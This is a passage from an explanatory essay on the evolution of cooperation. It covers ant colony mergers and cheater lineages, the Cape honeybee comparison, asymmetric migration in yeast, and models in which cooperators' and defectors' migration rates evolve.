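To test this, they paired groups of 500 ants from colonies more than 50 kilometres apart and put each pair in a container with a single nesting place. On the first day, about 28% of the encounters they staged between ants from different colonies led to biting. The fighting declined every day, and in all eight pairs it had stopped after four days on dry soil or five days on moist soil. When the experimenters then offered two new nesting places, ants from both colonies settled in the same one.

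Repeated contact made the ants more hostile in the bridge experiments, where each ant met a stranger for a few seconds and then returned to its own colony, but less hostile in the shared container, where the groups had nowhere else to live. Other ant species may also develop this kind of tolerance. Rockefeller University's *How ants distinguish friend from foe* describes work on whether other ants can learn to accept genetically different individuals.

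Merging seriously complicates the idea that hostility protects workers. When two colonies merge, nearly all the ants move in together, so workers and cheaters "migrate" at the same rate and few of them die. Migration cannot help cooperators under these conditions. Merging also removes the differences between colonies that make one a source and another a sink.

Even rare mergers could matter. If a colony of 10,000 ants has 400 cheaters and they leave at a rate of 0.01 per generation, four leave each generation, and one gets into another colony about every four generations. A merger would bring all 400 into contact with a new set of workers at once. One merger in about 1,500 generations would therefore transfer as many cheaters as all the individual intrusions over that time.

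We don't know how often wild colonies merge. In parts of Mie, most colonies, including many without cheaters, contain several lines, and Satow and colleagues argue that other routes to such a mixture are unlikely in this species. But wild colonies may be able to avoid each other more easily than groups in a plastic box. The experiments also included too few cheaters to show whether workers accept them as readily as they accept one another. If wild colonies do merge, measuring $h$ in autumn as well as summer would help.

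### Why the Cape honeybee is a weak comparison

Young and Belmonte contrast these ants with the Cape honeybee, whose parasitic workers destroy the colonies they invade. They argue that their model of movement towards faster growth agrees qualitatively with both cases. They also note that nobody has seen the bees or the ants reward cooperators or punish cheaters, so migration remains a possible explanation.

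This is a conjecture. The model's parameters do not come from measurements of either species. Comparing two species also can't establish that migration caused their different outcomes, because they differ in many other ways, such as honeybee colonies having queens.

The model's explanation for collapse also fits the invaded honeybee populations poorly. In the model, patches collapse when cooperators are much more mobile than defectors. In these honeybees, the defectors are parasites that survive by moving from colony to colony, so ordinary workers would have to move even more for the model to apply.

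A simpler explanation would be that the colonies differ in their defences. The researchers who introduced cheaters into ant colonies point out that Cape honeybee colonies also keep out parasitic workers of their own subspecies by telling nestmates from strangers. The colonies that die belong to the neighbouring subspecies. So $h$ may be high where colonies survive and low where they collapse, even though the defectors are mobile in both places. That would fit Bairagya and Chakraborty's model, but it too is a guess until somebody measures what proportion of parasites the collapsing colonies turn away.

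### Yeast cultures linked in a star

Microbes allow much tighter experimental control than ant colonies. Yeast cells that make the enzyme for breaking down sucrose keep a little of the sugar for themselves, so producers do better than non-producers when producers are rare. The two types can therefore coexist in an isolated culture, and cooperation does not inevitably collapse without migration.

In *Asymmetric migration decreases stability but increases resilience in a heterogeneous metapopulation* (2018), Limdi, Pérez-Escudero and colleagues linked yeast cultures in a star. The central culture exchanged cells with the outer ones, and more cells moved in one direction along a link than in the other. Every culture in the star ended up with a higher fraction of producers than an isolated culture.

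"Asymmetric" in the title means that migration was unequal between places, so the experiment is not the test of the theory that the title might suggest. When an experimenter transfers a drop of culture, producers and non-producers move in the proportions in which they are present, so both types leave a given culture at the same rate. In the model's notation, $\mu_C = \mu_D$ on every link and $\nu$ is zero.

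Producers could gain anyway because non-producers don't have an advantage in every yeast culture, so the proof for equal rates doesn't apply. The increase probably comes from population density. A culture that sends out more cells than it receives becomes sparser, and when few cells are supplying sugar, the little a producer keeps for itself benefits it more. Producers then make up a higher fraction of the cells that the culture sends to the rest of the star.

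Limdi and colleagues found that the cultures linked in a star, despite having more producers, tolerated less constant stress than isolated ones but recovered better from a temporary shock. Under constant stress, the outcome depends on the weakest cultures, and unequal migration weakens some of them by draining their cells. Recovery from a temporary shock depends on the strongest cultures, because one surviving culture can send out cells to restart the others.

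The same caution applies to the models of unequal patches, where cooperators also build up in some places and decline in others. We can't predict how a metapopulation will respond to a drought or a hard winter from the number of cooperators at equilibrium, which is this theory's measure of loss.

### The missing experiment

No experiment has yet tested the thresholds for excess migration loss. The ant studies measure parts of the model separately, such as the success of intruders or the survival of cheaters, and none changes how often each type migrates. In Limdi's yeast, both types moved together.

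The test could be run in yeast. Producers and non-producers can carry genes that make them glow in different colours, so a cell sorter could separate them. An experimenter could then move, say, 1% of the producers and 20% of the non-producers between identical cultures every day, and discard a chosen fraction of the migrants to set $h$.

The model predicts that the fraction of producers in such cultures depends only on the product $h(\mu_D - \mu_C)$, as long as the cultures stay alike and the payoffs depend only on the mix of types. Discarding all the migrants when the types' migration rates differ by 10 percentage points should give the same fraction as discarding half of them when the rates differ by 20. If both types migrate at the same rate, discarding more migrants should leave the fraction unchanged. Payoffs in yeast also depend on density, so the match would not be exact, but a large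 departure from this pattern would count against the theory.

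## Would natural selection keep defectors migrating more?

So far migration rates have been constants, but they can evolve if the tendency to migrate is inherited. Where migrants die, a defector that stays home has more descendants than one that migrates. Unless something offsets this advantage, defectors will evolve to migrate less, and cooperators will lose their protection.

### The advantage of staying at home

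In the earlier example of two equal patches with the ant payoffs, half of all migrants die, and cooperators leave at a rate of 0.015 and defectors at 0.5. At equilibrium, each patch has about 2,430 defectors, each with a payoff of 0.71. Crowding takes away 0.46 of this and deaths among migrants take away the other 0.25, so the number of defectors stays constant.

Now suppose a mutation produces a defector that leaves at a rate of only 0.01. It has the same payoff and faces the same crowding, but it loses 0.005 to migration instead of 0.25. In general, a rare defector with migration rate $\mu'$ multiplies at the rate

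$$f_D - \delta N - h\mu' = h(\mu_D - \mu')$$

which is 0.245 here. The mutant's descendants double about every three units of time, and after about 32 units they make up half of all defectors. Once they have replaced the others, the excess migration loss is $\nu = 0.5 \times (0.01 - 0.015) = -0.0025$. Migration now hurts cooperators slightly more than defectors, and both patches collapse.

A series of small mutations would have the same effect more slowly, since defectors gain from every reduction in their migration. Cooperators also gain by staying at home, but this can't save them. When half of all migrants die, neither type survives once the defectors' migration rate falls below about 0.02, even if cooperators have stopped migrating.

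A patch without defectors is no safer. In the group game, cooperators take over completely when $\nu$ is above 1/24, which leaves no defectors whose migration could evolve. But a cooperator's offspring can mutate into a defector that migrates little or not at all. Among cooperators that never leave, this defector multiplies at a rate of $1/24 - h\mu'$, where $\mu'$ is its migration rate and $h$ is the fraction of migrants that die. If half of all migrants die, any defector that leaves at a rate below 0.083 can invade.

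An excess loss large enough to save cooperators is also large enough to affect the evolution of migration. A defector that stops migrating gains $h\mu_D$, which is always at least as large as the excess loss that protects cooperators, $\nu = h(\mu_D - \mu_C)$.

### Why leave a source?

When every migrant survives, a defector risks nothing on the way, but one that leaves a source for a sink still ends up in a worse place. In the example where defectors spread out instantly, they multiply at a rate of $\Delta \approx 0.247$ in the source and decline at the same rate in the sink. A rare defector with migration rate $\mu'$ spends part of its time in each, and its descendants multiply at

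$$\sqrt{\Delta^2 + \mu'^2} - \mu'$$

This is 0.03 if a defector leaves at a rate of 1, about 0.17 at a rate of 0.1, and 0.247 if it never leaves. Defectors that migrate less always displace those that migrate more, and with these payoffs migration no longer saves cooperation once the defectors' rate drops below about 0.38.

Liang and Johnstone (2026), in *Evolution of Plastic Dispersal in Stable Environment*, derive a general rule behind this. In a stable population of unrelated individuals, the ratio of long-run descendants left by an individual that leaves a patch to those left by one that stays equals the patch's ratio of immigrants to emigrants. If the defectors in the ant example leave at a rate of 1, about 86 enter the source for every 100 that leave it, so a defector that leaves can expect about 14% fewer descendants than one that stays.

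In the sink the ratio is reversed, so leaving is advantageous. Liang and Johnstone point out that an organism wouldn't need to know anything about other patches, because in a stable population the local balance of births and deaths indicates whether it would benefit from leaving. Defectors that responded to this balance would stay in the source and leave the sink, the worst combination for cooperators.

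If some migrants die, emigrants must outnumber immigrants across the whole metapopulation. Selection then reduces migration until only accidental movement is left, such as seeds that the wind carries off. This extends a result that Alan Hastings published in 1983 for patches that differ in quality but don't change over time.

When some offspring always migrate by accident, selection can favor additional migration from a less productive island. Liang and Johnstone simulated two islands with 500 adults each, one with 50 offspring per adult and the other with 10, where at least 20% of offspring always left. On the productive island, migration stayed at that minimum. On the other, it evolved until departures matched arrivals, so half of the offspring left when half of all migrants died. But a minimum rate of migration protects cooperators only if it is higher for defectors, and there is no obvious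 reason why wind or water would carry off a larger share of defectors than of cooperators.

Wilson (2001) found in *The evolution of dispersal from source to sink populations* that migration from a source to a sink can be evolutionarily stable even in a constant environment. One of the conditions is that some individuals also move back. Defectors do move back in the two-patch model, but those that stay put still outcompete those that migrate, so return migration isn't enough.

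### Competition among relatives

The calculations above assume that a defector is no more closely related to its neighbours than to anyone else. In small groups, neighbours are often more closely related, so an individual that leaves makes room for its relatives.

William Hamilton and Robert May showed in 1977 how strong this effect can be. Kisdi (2016), in *Dispersal polymorphism in stable habitats*, describes the simplest version of their model. Each site supports one adult, which has a very large number of offspring and dies. A fraction $d$ of the offspring leave, a fraction $h$ of those die, and the rest land on random sites. One of the young at each site then takes it over. If a mutant parent sends away a fraction $d'$, the expected number of sites its offspring win is

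$$\frac{1-d'}{1-d'+(1-h)d} + \frac{(1-h)d'}{1-hd}$$

The first term is the chance of keeping the home site, and the second is the number of sites won elsewhere. At the stable value of $d$, no small change in $d'$ increases the sum. Setting the derivative to zero at $d' = d$ gives

$$d^* = \frac{1}{1+h}$$

Even if nearly every migrant dies, about half of the offspring should leave. Those that stay compete mostly with their siblings, so beyond a certain point the parent gains hardly anything by keeping more at home.

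The effect fades quickly in larger groups. Prigent and Mullon (2026), in *The coevolution of cooperation and socially-mediated dispersal*, use the corresponding formula for $N$ adults per group,

$$d^* = \frac{2}{1+2hN+\sqrt{1+4h^2N(N-1)}}$$

which gives these stable fractions of migrants:

| Adults per group | $h = 0.1$ | $h = 0.5$ | $h = 0.933$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 67% | 52% |
| 10 | 39% | 9.7% | 5.3% |
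| 100 | 4.9% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The last column uses the share of cheaters that failed to enter a foreign nest in the ant experiments. For a colony of 10,000, the formula gives a migration rate of about 0.00005. That is within an order of magnitude of the 0.00001 reported for workers, but nearly 200 times lower than the 0.01 reported for cheaters.

Ant colonies do not fit the formula well, because their members are clones and may be much more closely related than in an ordinary group of that size. Liang and Johnstone's version for relatives allows for this. When patches are equal and migrants land among strangers, selection favors leaving if an individual's relatedness to its competitors at home (1 for a clone, 0 for a stranger) is greater than $h$.

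The cheaters in a colony may all be clones of one intruder, but they also compete with the workers. If cheaters make up 4% of the colony, their average relatedness to everyone in it is only about 0.04, far below 0.933. It would exceed 0.933 only when nearly the whole colony consisted of cheaters. (The rule counts only competition for places. A cheater that leaves also stops exploiting the workers its relatives depend on, so the true threshold should be somewhat lower.)

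Competition among relatives can also maintain two migration rates in the same species. In Kisdi's model, some sites stand alone and the rest form one large patch. Evolution can produce a type that never migrates and lives only in the large patch, alongside a type that sends away more than half of its offspring and occupies all the solitary sites. If 30% of sites are solitary and half of all migrants die, the type that never migrates occupies 77% of the large patch. So lasting differences in migration don't require a public good, but nothing in this model implies that the mobile type would be the defectors.

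### When home is about to collapse

Staying put is a defector's best strategy only as long as its colony survives, because a lineage that never migrates dies out if the colony collapses.

By the rough estimate for the ants, cheaters that leave at a rate of 0.01 start three or four lasting new lines by the time they make up half of their colony, while those that leave at a rate of 0.003 start only one. A line that leaves more slowly could make up some of the difference during the colony's long decline, but a line that never left would start none. Workers in a colony without cheaters don't face this decline, so selection could favor more migration in defectors than in cooperators. This argument doesn't depend on groups being small.

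Selection for migration among defectors depends on colonies continuing to collapse. If the deaths of migrating defectors stabilised every colony, a line of defectors could persist without leaving, and selection would again favour those that stayed. Migration would then decline until colonies began to collapse and selection favoured leaving again. A metapopulation might therefore alternate between stable and collapsing colonies, or settle at a migration rate where some colonies always collapse. None of the models here covers this process for patches as large as an ant colony.

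Empty patches also favour migration, because immigrants face little competition there. Parvinen (2013), in *Joint evolution of altruistic cooperation and dispersal in a metapopulation*, notes that external catastrophes and natural swings in population size can leave patches empty. But defectors have no cooperators to exploit in an empty patch, so these patches may favour cooperators that migrate more than defectors.

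### When cooperation and migration evolve together

Which pairing emerges depends on the model. Hochberg, Rankin and Taborsky (2008), in *The coevolution of cooperation and dispersal in social groups*, calculated the best strategies for individuals in groups of relatives. Cooperators pay a cost to produce the good, and defectors who stay in the group deplete it. Members that leave neither produce the good nor deplete it, but they pay a cost for leaving, which can differ between the two types.

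In the first version of their model, the proportion of cooperators is fixed and leaving reduces both types' fitness equally. Defectors leave more than cooperators when cooperators are common and the good is productive. A cooperator is then valuable at home, while a defector helps its relatives by leaving, so its departure is a kind of cooperation. If cooperators are rare and the good is poor or takes a lot to produce, cooperators achieve little at home and leave more than defectors.

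In the second version, the proportion of cooperators evolves too. When both types persist, only the type with the lower cost of leaving migrates. Hochberg and colleagues expect this to be the defectors, because cooperators have already spent resources on the shared good. Their conclusion that defectors generally become the migrants depends heavily on that expectation, since cooperators would migrate instead if their cost of leaving were lower.

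The model also lets one genetic strategy produce both cooperators and defectors, so a departing defector can benefit cooperating relatives. This assumption fits a body or a family in which members take different roles, but it fits the ants less well because their cheaters form a separate lineage and the relatives they leave behind are other cheaters.

Parvinen explicitly modelled births, deaths and moves in an unlimited number of patches, each with room for at most ten individuals. Contributing to the public good raises an individual's death rate and raises the birth rate of everyone in the patch. Catastrophes occasionally empty a patch. The amount an individual contributes and the rate at which it leaves its patch evolve separately, in small steps.

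When catastrophes are rare, groups are too large and too loosely related for cooperation to evolve. In the main example, cooperation appears once the catastrophe rate exceeds about 0.3. At that rate, a patch lasts about three times as long as an individual takes to produce one offspring without any shared good. At somewhat higher rates, the population splits into cooperators and defectors, which contribute nothing.

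Below a catastrophe rate of about 0.45, defectors are in the majority and cooperators migrate more, which lets them reach patches before defectors do. Above it, cooperators are common and defectors migrate more, because a defector that leaves finds plenty of cooperators to exploit and avoids competing with related defectors at home. But if a lone individual can benefit from its own contribution, cooperators migrate more throughout the range in which both types persist.

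Parvinen gives exact migration rates for one case, with a catastrophe rate of 0.4. Defectors leave at a rate of 1.480 and cooperators at 1.505, a difference of less than 2%. About a tenth of migrants die before they settle, so $\nu$ is about −0.0025. Cooperators survive here because they colonise empty patches and live among relatives, even though the difference in migration slightly harms them.

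Evolution can also destroy the whole population, which biologists call evolutionary suicide. Selection reduces contributions until births no longer make up for deaths and catastrophes. This happened in a simulation that had a catastrophe rate of 0.7 and started with frequent migration. Selection favoured less migration, which would have helped by keeping relatives together, but selection against contributing was much stronger and the population died out first. In the two-patch model, by contrast, cooperators lose their protection when defectors migrate less.

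Prigent and Mullon provide clearer support for the idea that selection can keep defectors migrating more. In their model, groups have a fixed size (four adults in the main examples), and offspring can adjust their chance of leaving to the number of cooperators in their parents' group. If additional contributions bring slowly diminishing returns, the population can split into full cooperators and full defectors. When 15% of migrants died, cooperators left less often than defectors on average, so cooperators helped mostly relatives while defectors exploited mostly strangers. Earlier models in which offspring couldn't respond to their group also had cooperators migrating less than defectors.

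Both types left more often when their group contained more cooperators, and cooperators responded more strongly, because a cooperative group produces many related offspring that compete for a fixed number of places, as on Kroumi's islands. Prigent and Mullon found that with linear returns, cooperation either disappeared or took over completely, sometimes even when contributors gave up 0.3 and got back only 0.25. A lasting difference between mobile defectors and sedentary cooperators therefore needs both small groups and a shared good with the right kind of returns.

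Spatial models, in which individuals interact with their neighbours, also disagree. Hochberg and colleagues describe one by Koella in which altruists stayed close to home while cheaters evolved to travel farther and exploit the altruists' clusters. In another, by Le Galliard and others, altruism could select for greater mobility, and the population never split into two types. In *Collective Chasing Behavior between Cooperators and Defectors in the Spatial Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Ichinose, Saito and Suzuki (2013) found that cooperation persisted while cooperators and defectors chased each other across a grid.

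Judging by the examples that Hochberg and colleagues collected, mobility in nature seems to go with defection more often than with cooperation. Some mole rats hardly help in their colony and later leave it, and cichlid fish that are preparing to leave help less. These cases don't show that selection favoured migration in defectors, since dominant animals may evict members that don't help. One exception to the pattern is *Myxococcus* bacteria, which swarm over soft surfaces using a form of movement that burdens the individual and works only in a group, so cooperation itself helps them spread.

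### How long can unequal rates last?

Fixed migration rates are a fair assumption if cooperators and defectors respond to each other much faster than migration evolves. This is doubtful at the high rates that produce a strong rescue. In the first example above, defectors that seldom migrate become as common as mobile ones in only about 32 generations. Bairagya and Chakraborty held the rates constant in simulations lasting 15,000 units of time, each roughly a generation.

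At the rates reported for the ants, selection is much slower. If 93.3% of migrants die, the line of a cheater that never leaves grows faster than that of one that leaves at a rate of 0.01, by about 0.0093 per generation. If it started as one of 400 cheaters in a colony, its line would need about 640 generations to make up half of them. We can therefore treat the ants' rates as constant over a few decades.

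The estimated age of the cheater lineage, 200 to 9,200 generations, extends well beyond that. If the age is near the lower end, cheaters may still migrate because too little time has passed for selection to stop them. The cheaters also reproduce asexually, so a less mobile line couldn't evolve until a suitable mutation arose. If the age is near the upper end, there was probably enough time, and the collapse of infected colonies is the most plausible reason cheaters still leave.

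In the yeast experiment proposed earlier, the experimenter would set the migration rates by moving the cells, and the cells couldn't evolve to avoid transfer. The experiment could therefore test whether excess migration loss saves cooperators, but not whether natural selection would maintain that loss. For the ants, the first step would be to measure whether lines of cheaters differ in how readily they leave, since selection can't change their migration rate unless they do.
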